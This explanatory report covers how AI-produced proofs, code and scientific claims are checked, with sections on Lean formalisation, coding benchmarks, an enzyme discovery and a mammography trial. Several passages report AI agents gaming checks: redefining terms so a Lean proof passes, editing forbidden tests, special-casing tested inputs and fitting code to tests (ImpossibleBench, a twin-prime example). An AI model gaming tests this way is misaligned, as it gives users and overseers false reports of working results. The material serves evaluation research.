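In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta* reports that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, and that project ran from 2003 to 2014.

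Those eleven years included the time Hales's team took to write the formal proof, whereas Alpöge and Claude had finished theirs before the announcement, so it would be unfair to compare them with the single day in which people checked the Riemann proof. The four years of refereeing are a fairer comparison, and at the end of them the referees still acknowledged a 1% doubt. That figure was their impression of one exceptionally difficult proof, so it can't serve as an error rate for refereeing in general.

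Xataka also reports that Sutherland put the chance of something being wrong with the Riemann proof at approximately zero. That estimate is reasonable for honest mistakes. A referee can miss an ordinary gap through tiredness or misplaced trust in a citation, and several AI reviewers missed the gaps in Enomoto's paper. The kernel rejects any proof with such a gap. An error in the Riemann proof could have passed only by triggering faults in Lean's kernel, nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean together, while still producing exactly the statement in Mathlib.

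Deliberate deception is harder to rule out, but the shorter proof helps with that too, because there are far fewer places to hide an attack in 76,000 lines than in 17 million.

Human referees can also ask whether a result is believable and whether they understand why it holds, but a kernel does neither. Few mathematicians expected the Collatz conjecture to be false, so the disproof was bound to attract suspicion. A false proof of a result they already believed could go unquestioned for much longer.

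## Does the checked statement say what its readers think it says?

A proof checker can work perfectly and still accept a theorem that nobody meant to prove. In January 2026, a project on prime numbers needed a Lean proof of an inequality. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, translated the inequality from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. AlphaProof, an AI prover from Google DeepMind, then proved the Lean version very quickly.

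The inequality contained the term n^(3/2). The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* that Lean divided 3 by 2 as whole numbers, which gives 1, so the term became n^1. For n = 100, the intended value is 1,000 but Lean's value is 100. Tao had reviewed the Lean version and thought it looked right. After a contributor pointed out the mistake, he approved a corrected statement, which meant throwing away the proof.

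*Autoformalisation* is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematics into a formal language such as Lean. One thing that makes it error-prone is that Lean gives a value to many expressions that a mathematician would read differently or call undefined:

| Expression | What a reader may expect | Value in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 / 2, for whole numbers | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 − 5, for whole numbers from 0 upwards | −3 | 0 |
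| 1 / 0 | Undefined | 0 |
| Smallest member of an empty set of whole numbers from 0 upwards | Doesn't exist | 0 |

Tao calls the episode a minor speedbump. Somebody would eventually have tried to use the inequality in a later proof, and that proof would have failed because it needed n^(3/2), not n. But no later proof would expose a mistake in how the project's final theorems are stated, so this protection depends on those statements being correct.

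### Which misstatements get through

If a translation error makes a statement false, the kernel should reject every attempt to prove it. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) report that this happened three times while they built a library of about 30,000 lines on the theory of machine learning. One faulty statement used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve. That bound can hold if the curve only falls, but not if it rises above the rectangle.

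All three statements had passed several rounds of review by the AI agent itself. The agent kept reporting `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, and suggested larger and larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues present these as examples of the danger of proving a false statement, but the agent never finished a proof, so the errors mainly wasted time.

A statement that is true but isn't the intended one is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a proof of it. The mistake can also be in a definition. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many of them. An agent could "prove" it like this:

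```lean
def TwinPrime (p : Nat) : Prop := p % 2 = 1

theorem infinitely_many (n : Nat) : ∃ p, p > n ∧ TwinPrime p := by
  exact ⟨2 * n + 1, by omega, by unfold TwinPrime; omega⟩
```

The last two lines look like the twin prime conjecture and its proof, but the first line defines a "twin prime" as any odd number, so the agent has proved only that there are infinitely many odd numbers. Checking the list of axioms would not expose the problem, because the agent changed the meaning of the statement and then gave a valid proof of it.

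Agents do take such shortcuts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study of a swarm (a large group of agents working together) in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. It also describes an accidental case from the physics of gases. A theorem referred to a class of "test" functions, but as defined, the class contained only the function that is zero everywhere, so the theorem was trivially true. A human reviewer noticed the problem.

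People also misstate the tasks they set for AI systems. ScienceBoard, a set of tasks for testing AI agents, contains 26 Lean tasks, and a public report found faults in 13 of them. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) left out all 26 for this reason. According to that paper, nine required proofs of false statements. Another had contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved, so an agent could pass without making the intended argument.

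The most ambitious attempt to translate mathematics in bulk had worse problems. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified items in about 500,000 lines of code. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who examined the result. Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalised, but a user who looked through that book couldn't find a single accurate formalisation. These are forum comments, not a systematic audit, so they don't give an error rate for all 26 books. But Meta had checked the meaning of the translations, mostly with other AI systems, and those checks missed faults that readers found quickly.

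### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that their solutions can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite after a finite time. The proof, which also has a Lean version, is about a fluid driven by a smooth outside force. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that most people who talk about the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without such a force, so someone who reads only that AI has solved it may believe more than the theorem establishes.

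OpenAI published a 166-page paper with Lean code that it described as formalising the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code establishes the final theorem, but they show that in places it doesn't confirm the written argument. They take no position on whether the written argument is correct.

They introduce the problem with a much simpler theorem. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

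Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a false proof of the theorem that a polynomial p(x) is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof used the factorisation p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) = 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it instead returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Both factors are at least zero when x ≥ −1, so the theorem follows.

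Eigner and colleagues call an artefact *statement-faithful* if it establishes the same claim as the original, and *argument-faithful* if it also follows the author's reasoning. ChatGPT's proof was only statement-faithful, so Lean's check shows that the theorem is true but not that the original proof is correct.

The clearest example in OpenAI's paper is Lemma 8.6. A lemma is an intermediate result, and this one is about reversing a derivative. Starting from a smooth function F of two variables that repeats in both directions and averages to zero, it finds the function N⁻¹F whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F. The lemma then limits how large the derivatives of N⁻¹F can be:

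| | To bound the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F, use |
|---|---|
| Written paper | The first m + 4 derivatives of F |
| Lean code | The first m + 5 derivatives of F |

The Lean version is weaker because it needs more information about F. The two proofs also differ. Both break F into waves and add up their contributions. Let k be a wave's frequency. Reversing the derivative can magnify the wave by a factor of about k, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to about k^m. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the wave's original size is at most about 1/k^(m+4). Its contribution is therefore at most about

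k · k^m / k^(m+4) = 1/k³

In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near k grows in proportion to k, so the total is roughly the sum of k · 1/k³ = 1/k² over all frequencies, which is finite. The Lean proof assumes one more derivative, which makes each wave's contribution at most about 1/k⁴ and the total easier to bound.

This calculation suggests that four extra derivatives are enough and that the written lemma is correct. But the evidence for the lemma is the calculation, since the Lean code proves only a weaker estimate with five. That estimate is enough for the formal proof of the final theorem because F is smooth, so a fifth derivative always exists.

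Bastounis and colleagues' other example is a bound on the effect of pressure. The written proof cites a known theorem about the Riesz transform, a mathematical operation. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same operation and reaches a different bound, which contains an extra quantity. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the written version only at almost every moment.

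The way AI systems write formal proofs makes such differences likely. A model drafts a Lean proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. This process doesn't reward staying close to the written argument, and if that argument is wrong, the model has to depart from it to produce a proof that Lean accepts.

How much the mismatches matter depends on what a reader wants from the paper. Someone who wants to know whether a driven fluid can blow up needs only the final theorem, and neither example casts doubt on it. Someone who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in a new paper, or to learn a new method from this one, has to check the estimate's written proof. The two examples don't show how much of the paper differs from the code, because Bastounis and colleagues went looking for mismatches and chose which ones to present.

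### What no program can decide

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their example is a textbook that defines n as the smallest whole number, from 0 upwards, for which a certain equation has no solution in such numbers. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that

(r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1

This is true of any number r. But r exists only if some n has the required property, and a faithful translation has to preserve that condition. Whether such an n exists may be easy to settle for a single equation. For x + y − n = 0, x = n and y = 0 is a solution whatever n is, so no n has the property and r doesn't exist. Lean can still accept the textbook's remark if the translation uses Lean's function for the smallest member of a set. That function returns 0 for the empty set, so n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and both sides equal 4.

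The theorem is about the whole class of such equations. If they can have nine or more unknowns besides n, no single program can correctly determine for every equation whether a suitable n exists. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Bastounis and colleagues prove that even a machine that could somehow solve the halting problem would fail on their equations.

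The theorem rules out a translator that is always right and always gives an answer, so the paper's informal summary, that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem, sounds more discouraging than it should. People can still check a particular translation, and the equation x + y − n = 0 took two lines to settle. A translator can also answer "undecided", or write the doubtful assumption into the translated theorem, so that it begins "If such an n exists". Ordinary papers rarely define numbers in this way, and the theorem doesn't show how often translations of them go wrong.

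Eigner and colleagues use the theorem to argue that people must stay involved in checking. The theorem supports this only weakly, since people don't have a method that works for all the equations either. A better reason is that some questions are about what the author meant, and the author can answer those.

### The audit of OpenAI's ten proofs

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results on long-standing problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness.

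*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 written assessments of the ten chapters and found that no confirmed error in a main result remained. It distinguishes the theorem in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement that OpenAI advertised, because evidence for one may not support the others. For example, the chapter on Connes's rigidity conjecture claims an infinite family of counterexamples. Another mathematician independently found a single pair, which confirms that the conjecture is false but not that the infinite family exists.

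Chapter 8, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, resembles the Navier–Stokes case. Neither of its two reviewers found an error, but one asked for major revisions because several steps were too compressed to check. The repository lists a complete Lean proof of the main result. If the formal statement matches the conjecture, the conjecture is settled, though the manuscript may still not explain why it is true.

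In Chapter 6, the reviewers made the translation error. In an early assessment, they objected that a condition about probabilities was the wrong way round. In the manuscript, a bar over one symbol showed that it was the probability of failure, but the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was reasonable for the formula as extracted, and the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the original.

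The audit is favourable evidence, but the 18 documents are not 18 independent checks. Some chapters had only one assessment, and several assessments left difficult steps unchecked. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that they organised the reviews and wrote some of the material they were judging.

### Verified software

A program can also come with a proof. The formal statement is then called a *specification*, a precise description of what the program should do. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after first fixing bugs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this with seL4, an operating system core that took experts 20 person-years to verify.

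One of the proved properties is that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error, whatever input they receive. Memory errors are a common way for attackers to take over a program, so this is worth knowing. But the guarantee has several limits:

- It covers inputs up to a set size.
- It covers programs that do one thing at a time, and not programs whose parts run simultaneously.
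- It applies to the test programs on one family of processors, RISC-V, so an application that uses the library differently may fall outside it.
- It rules out memory errors, but a program without memory errors can still give wrong answers.

A customer who reads only that the library is "formally verified" could easily assume that none of these limits exist.

The compression program lean-zip shows that bugs can exist outside a specification. Its central theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data. Later testing found bugs that don't contradict this theorem, one in the part of the program that reads archive files, which had no proof, and another in the software that runs compiled Lean programs.

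The theorem is also a weak specification on its own. A "compressor" that left every file unchanged would satisfy it, because decompression could leave the file unchanged too. To rule this out, the specification would also have to require the output to follow a standard format or be smaller than the input for typical files. Someone has to think of such requirements and write them down, because a proof covers only the properties in the specification.

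### How to check a statement

Eigner and colleagues propose a *fidelity audit* to check whether an artefact matches its claim. Four of its measures are especially useful for formal proofs.

The first safeguard is to freeze the statement before anyone tries to prove it. If an agent can edit the statement while working on the proof, it may add an assumption or weaken the conclusion when it gets stuck. Comparator's challenge file prevents this for the final theorem, because the reader supplies the statement. Zhang and colleagues also recommend that a person review every statement and look for counterexamples before the proof begins.

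The next step is to translate the formal statement back into plain language as literally as possible. A literal translation of Tao's inequality would include "n to the power of 3 divided by 2, rounded down", which most mathematicians would question immediately. The translation has to come from the code alone, because a person or AI system that has just seen the original text may write down what the code was supposed to mean. Bastounis and colleagues warn that this reverse translation can be unfaithful too.

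The checker can then change one hypothesis or number and run the proof again. The polynomial theorem is true for x ≥ −1 but false for x ≥ −2, since p(−2) = −9. If Lean still accepted a proof after this change, the formal statement would have to mean something other than the intended theorem. In Tao's case, changing the exponent from 3/2 to 7/4 would make no difference, because both round down to 1. A proof may sometimes still pass for a harmless reason, such as an assumption the theorem never needed, so an unexpected pass is a reason to look more closely but doesn't by itself show a mistake.

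Finally, a person has to settle any ambiguity that could change the result, as with the maximum of 0.37. Each claim in the audit then gets one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Example |
|---|---|
| Faithful | A Lean theorem with the same assumptions and conclusion as the claim |
| Proof changed | The polynomial theorem, proved with a different factorisation |
| Statement changed | Tao's inequality, and the lemma with five derivatives |
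| Undecided | "The maximum is 0.37", until the author explains what it means |
| Not proven | A faithful Lean statement whose proof still contains `sorry` |

Nobody knows how well the audit works. Eigner and colleagues did not run it on their worked example and have not measured how many mismatches it finds. In their current version, the same AI model writes the formal statements, reads them back and carries out the audit, so it could make the same misreading at each step.

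### Why the statement is easier to read than the proof

These measures are practical because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge released in November 2026, has about 17 million lines. Sutherland's checks confirmed that it proves Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which fits in a few. Put into words, it is that a complex number s must have real part 1/2 if it meets three conditions:

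- The zeta function, which Mathlib calls `riemannZeta`, is zero at s.
- No whole number n from 0 upwards makes s equal to −2(n + 1).
- s is not 1.

The condition about −2(n + 1) excludes the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The number 1 has to be excluded because the zeta function has no finite value there but Mathlib has to assign one. A careful reader would also check that 1/2 is a division of real numbers, which it is. In whole-number division, 1/2 would be 0 and the statement would be false.

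The reader also has to know what `riemannZeta` means, and its definition depends on other definitions. But many mathematicians use these definitions, and Mathlib contains proofs that the function has the expected properties, which would be hard to prove if the definition were wrong. New definitions written by an AI system for a single theorem haven't been tested in these ways, so they need the closest reading.

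Nobody has to read the intermediate lemmas to trust the final theorem. If a lemma is misstated, either the later steps that need it will fail, as Tao expected, or they will work with the lemma as stated. In both cases, the kernel accepts the final theorem only if its proof is valid. OpenAI's Lean code, for example, can use five derivatives throughout without affecting what it finally proves.

Much of this advantage disappears when readers want to rely on every result in a paper or textbook, as users of Meta's 45,000 items would. For these cases, *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool that compares a paper with its Lean code and labels each result as formalised, partly matched, stated without a complete proof, planned or missing. When someone changes the code, LeanTrail checks the proofs again and keeps its earlier judgements only for statements that haven't changed.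 An agent therefore can't improve a paper's record by adding unrelated theorems that compile.

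## What do tests and experiments show?

Anthropic's proofs about software libraries cover every input up to a set size, but most programs have no such proof. Programmers instead run a program on selected inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Each comparison is a *test*, and a program's tests make up its *test suite*.

Suppose the delivery firm asks an AI agent for a function that calculates the delivery fee. Orders of $50 or more are free, and all others cost $4. The agent writes this Python code with two tests:

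```python
def delivery_fee(order_total):
    if order_total > 50:
        return 0
    return 4

assert delivery_fee(20) == 4
assert delivery_fee(80) == 0
```

An `assert` line stops the program if the statement in it is false. Both statements are true, so the suite passes. But the second line has `>` where it should have `>=`, so a customer who spends exactly $50 will pay $4.

The suite establishes the fee for orders of $20 and $80. Relying on it for other amounts assumes that the function treats similar orders alike, which is usually reasonable but often fails at a boundary, so an experienced programmer would also test $50. Random tests are less efficient. If a bug affects one order in 1,000, a hundred random tests will miss it about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), and it takes about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of finding it.

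A test also depends on where its expected answers come from. If the agent had misread the rule as "more than $50", it might have added a test that a $50 order costs $4. The code and the test would then have contained the same mistake, and the test would have passed. This is a particular danger in research, where AI-generated code can run and still implement the wrong algorithm, as Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI for Auto-Research*.

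One solution is to check the work against a program that people already trust. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, models rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, and hidden tests compare the new program's output with the original's. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, even failed attempts typically pass 90% or more of the tests, so a program with that score may still lack something its users need.

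### Would anyone accept the code?

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from open-source projects. Each began as a bug report or feature request that someone has since resolved. A model receives the report or request, along with the original code, and proposes a change. Hidden tests then check whether the change solves the problem without breaking anything that worked before.

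METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares these tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which proposed changes (pull requests, or PRs) to accept (merge) into a project. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used that figure to adjust for differences of opinion among maintainers. Even after the adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Before the adjustment, judging by METR's figures, the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of those AI changes.

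The maintainers rejected some of the changes because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Style matters much less to someone who needs a script once than to people who will maintain the code for years. The tests' false-pass rate therefore depends on whether the claim is that a change fixes the problem or that it is ready to merge.

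METR also gave the models only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their changes after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figures don't measure what current models produce. They still show how much a benchmark score can differ from maintainers' decisions.

Tests can also reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. One problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Another problem's description mentioned one fault, but its tests covered three.

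OpenAI picked these problems because the model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That figure represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It then audited that one too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Some tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

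The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must pass at least a third of the broken ones, and those passes are hard to interpret. Overly strict tests lower s, the share of correct work that passes, while tests that check too little raise f, the false-pass rate. Tests that check too little matter more to someone deciding whether to trust code that has passed.

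### Grading what a maintainer would merge

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is meant to close the gap that METR measured. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that some requirements are "blockers", and a change that fails any of them scores zero. If a change meets them all, its score also depends on qualities such as readability.

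One task shows why ordinary tests aren't enough. The model has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used it for only the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The program currently prints the same text either way, so no test of the output can find the fault. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each of those warnings will go there.

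FrontierCode also checks the tests that agents write and its own graders. If an agent writes a test for a bug it has fixed, the grader runs that test on the old code, where it has to fail, because a test that passes with the bug still present hasn't detected it. Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to get a bad solution past the grader, then writes an unusual but correct one to see whether the grader wrongly rejects it. Cognition says the result is 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-bench Pro, although elsewhere in the same announcement the 81% refers to both false passes and wrongly rejected solutions.

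The second version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks and puts more weight on thoroughness. A prompt may mention a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in another part, and a good solution fixes both. The scores are much lower than on the previous version:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
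| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, according to Anthropic's figures in Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. A change that meets every blocker can still lose points for quality, so the share of changes that passed must be at least 49.1% and may be much higher. Tests and language models judge the changes by criteria that maintainers wrote, but no maintainer reads the individual changes. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of changes that maintainers would merge.

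A maintainer's approval is also an imperfect check. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and reviewers often found subtle problems in solutions taken from the projects. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in code the maintainers had accepted.

### How a model learns the test

The delivery firm's two tests would also accept this function:

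```python
def delivery_fee(order_total):
    return 4 if order_total == 20 else 0
```

A faulty function that charges only customers who spend exactly $20, but still passes the tests, would receive the same reward as a correct function in training that rewards passing them. If the faulty function is also easier to find, the training will encourage reward hacking.

Measuring how often models cheat on tests is normally difficult, because a model can also pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solved this problem by changing the tests so that they contradicted the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The agents were told to follow the instructions and to stop if a test was wrong, so they could pass only by cheating.

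GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks in which a single test had the wrong answer. It passed 54% in another version, where two tests required different answers to the same question, so no program could pass both without cheating. In the first version, an agent might conceivably have taken the altered test for a correction, despite its instructions, but that would not explain the passes in the second. On short programming puzzles with one wrong test, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

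The simplest method was to edit the tests, which the agents had been told not to do. Some agents added a special case for the tested input, such as a line that returns "not prime" for 7. Others counted calls to a function so that it could give a different answer the second time. Others returned an object for which every comparison with an expected answer was true.

Small changes to the agents' working conditions made a large difference to how often they cheated. When Zhong and colleagues let agents hand a faulty task to a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though the same option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but not from writing special cases to pass them. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, because agents couldn't see the wrong answers they had to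 match. But it also made them worse at the original tasks, where seeing the tests helps them understand what the user wants.

These models are old. Judging by Gray Swan's benchmark, the best current models cheat far less, although the benchmark's rates aren't directly comparable with these.

Hidden tests don't help if the model has already learned the answers. SWE-bench Verified uses public code, which models are trained on. In its audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible from the description alone. One task required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had added a setting with that name. When prompted, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of some official solutions word for word.

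Cognition keeps its tasks private for this reason. A firm can do something similar by testing an agent on its own unpublished code and keeping a few tests that it never uses for training or feedback. But each time developers use those tests to choose between versions of an agent, they favour whichever version happens to do well on them, so scores on even hidden tests gradually become less reliable.

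### Results that nobody wrote in advance

Whoever writes a software test decides what the right answer is. In an experiment, researchers choose the question, the equipment and the method, but they can't decide the result. If an AI system predicts that a protein copies RNA into DNA, researchers can check in a test tube whether it does, and how well the prediction is written has no effect on the outcome.

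Researchers can run ten experiments and publish only one, pick the analysis that gives the result they hoped for, or misinterpret what they see. An experiment is therefore a better external check if the researchers state their prediction and analysis beforehand and another laboratory can repeat the experiment.

Experiments also need *controls*, comparison runs that help rule out other explanations. To test whether the protein makes DNA, a researcher would run the same reaction with a disabled version of it. If DNA appears there too, something else in the tube is making it. Without this control, the researcher could mistake contamination for a discovery.

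### An enzyme system with no known function

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The search began with an instruction to look for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the AI agents searched a database with 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20.

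One agent read the DNA next to an enzyme's gene as plain text and noticed a short pattern repeating at regular intervals. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for similar cases. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. In CRISPR, cells copy the stretch of repeats into short RNAs, which guide an enzyme to matching DNA.

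Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Claude's search would have taken an expert weeks or months. The result is easy to check because anyone with the sequence can count the repeats. But nobody can yet tell from a sequence what an unfamiliar system does. Finding out takes laboratory work, and human scientists did all of it.

Their early experiments showed that the repeats produce a series of separate short RNAs. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that, in earlier measurements of one such virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA fifteen minutes after infection. This is some evidence that they have a function, since a by-product made in that quantity would use substantial resources, but it doesn't show what the function is.

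The system, which Anthropic calls ART, could turn out to be several different things. The table lists the main claims someone might make about it, with the kind of evidence each needs:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular repeats lie beside the two genes | The DNA sequence | Established |
| The repeats produce separate short RNAs | RNA measurements | Supported by Anthropic's experiments |
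| The enzyme is active | A reaction with the purified enzyme, and a control | Not shown |
| The enzyme uses these RNAs | Changing or removing the RNAs | Not shown |
| ART helps the virus | Infections with and without ART | Unknown |
| Scientists can program ART to edit DNA | New RNAs that send it to chosen DNA | Not shown |

Goel's article says that researchers "later validated" ART in a laboratory, but this is true only of the claim in the second row. Its headline calls ART a gene-editing system, which is the claim in the last row. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more careful, calling the finding "preliminary" and saying that it "may constitute" a new gene-editing mechanism.

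ART's resemblance to CRISPR makes that worth testing, but there are clear differences. SMARTmania reports that the gaps between ART's repeats are 120 to 220 DNA letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR, and that the genes for CRISPR's cutting enzymes are missing. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a similar structure doesn't show that ART can cut, copy, insert or edit anything.

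Not every part was new, either. Researchers had described one of the reverse transcriptases and the DNA beside it in 2021, and who deserves credit for recognising the whole system is in dispute. Novelty is a separate claim that no experiment on the virus can settle.

### Five years to test a mammogram reader

Finding out whether a technology helps patients takes more than test-tube experiments on proteins. Researchers use *randomised trials*, in which chance decides who gets the new method. If they compared clinics that use AI with clinics that don't, any difference might come from the patients, the equipment or the doctors. Random assignment makes two large groups similar on average, including in ways nobody has thought to measure.

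A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested AI in breast cancer screening. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer from each image and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest risk. In interim results, this reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

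To find out whether the method missed more cancers, the researchers had to wait. A cancer that a woman's doctors discover after a clear mammogram and before her next screening is called an *interval cancer*. Some interval cancers grew after the screening, but others were visible and the readers overlooked them. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet* in January, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*:

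| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Dividing the first row by the sum of the first two gives the third, which for the AI group is 338/(338 + 82). A clear mammogram counts as passing a check, and the share of cancers missed this way fell from 26.2% to 19.5%. False alarms did not become more common.

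The higher detection rate is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that women were better off, because it rises whether or not finding a cancer helps the patient. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily.

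Interval cancers are a better measure here because finding harmless cancers doesn't improve the result. Their rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and it did. It therefore showed that the AI method was not much worse at preventing interval cancers and needed far less of the radiologists' time. It didn't establish whether the method was better, and it would take even longer to learn whether it saves lives.

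The first women joined in April 2021 and the last in December 2022. With two years of follow-up and the time needed for analysis, almost five years passed between the first enrolment and the final result.

### What each kind of check costs and covers

| | Software tests | Laboratory experiments | Randomised trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a result | Seconds to hours | Days to months for one question | Often years |
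| Main cost | Writing good tests | Skilled staff, materials and equipment | Many participants and long follow-up |
| How wrong work passes | Untested cases, or code written to fit the tests | Contamination, missing controls or selective reporting | Chance, or an outcome that doesn't match the benefit claimed |
| Where the result may not carry over | Other inputs and other software | Living organisms and other species | Other populations, equipment and versions |

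Of the three, only trials usually have a false-pass rate set in advance. If AI-supported reading had really raised interval cancers by 20%, a trial judged by the usual 95% confidence interval would have wrongly cleared it about one time in forty. That figure covers only errors due to chance and assumes the researchers ran the trial properly.

Programmers can estimate a test suite's false-pass rate, the share of errors it misses, by planting errors in a working program and counting how many the tests catch. This is called *mutation testing*. If a suite catches 85 of 100 planted errors, its false-pass rate is about 15% for errors of that kind. Real mistakes may be harder to catch, especially ones that whoever planted the errors would also have overlooked. Laboratory experiments vary too much for a single false-pass rate, and scientists mostly rely on controls and repetition.

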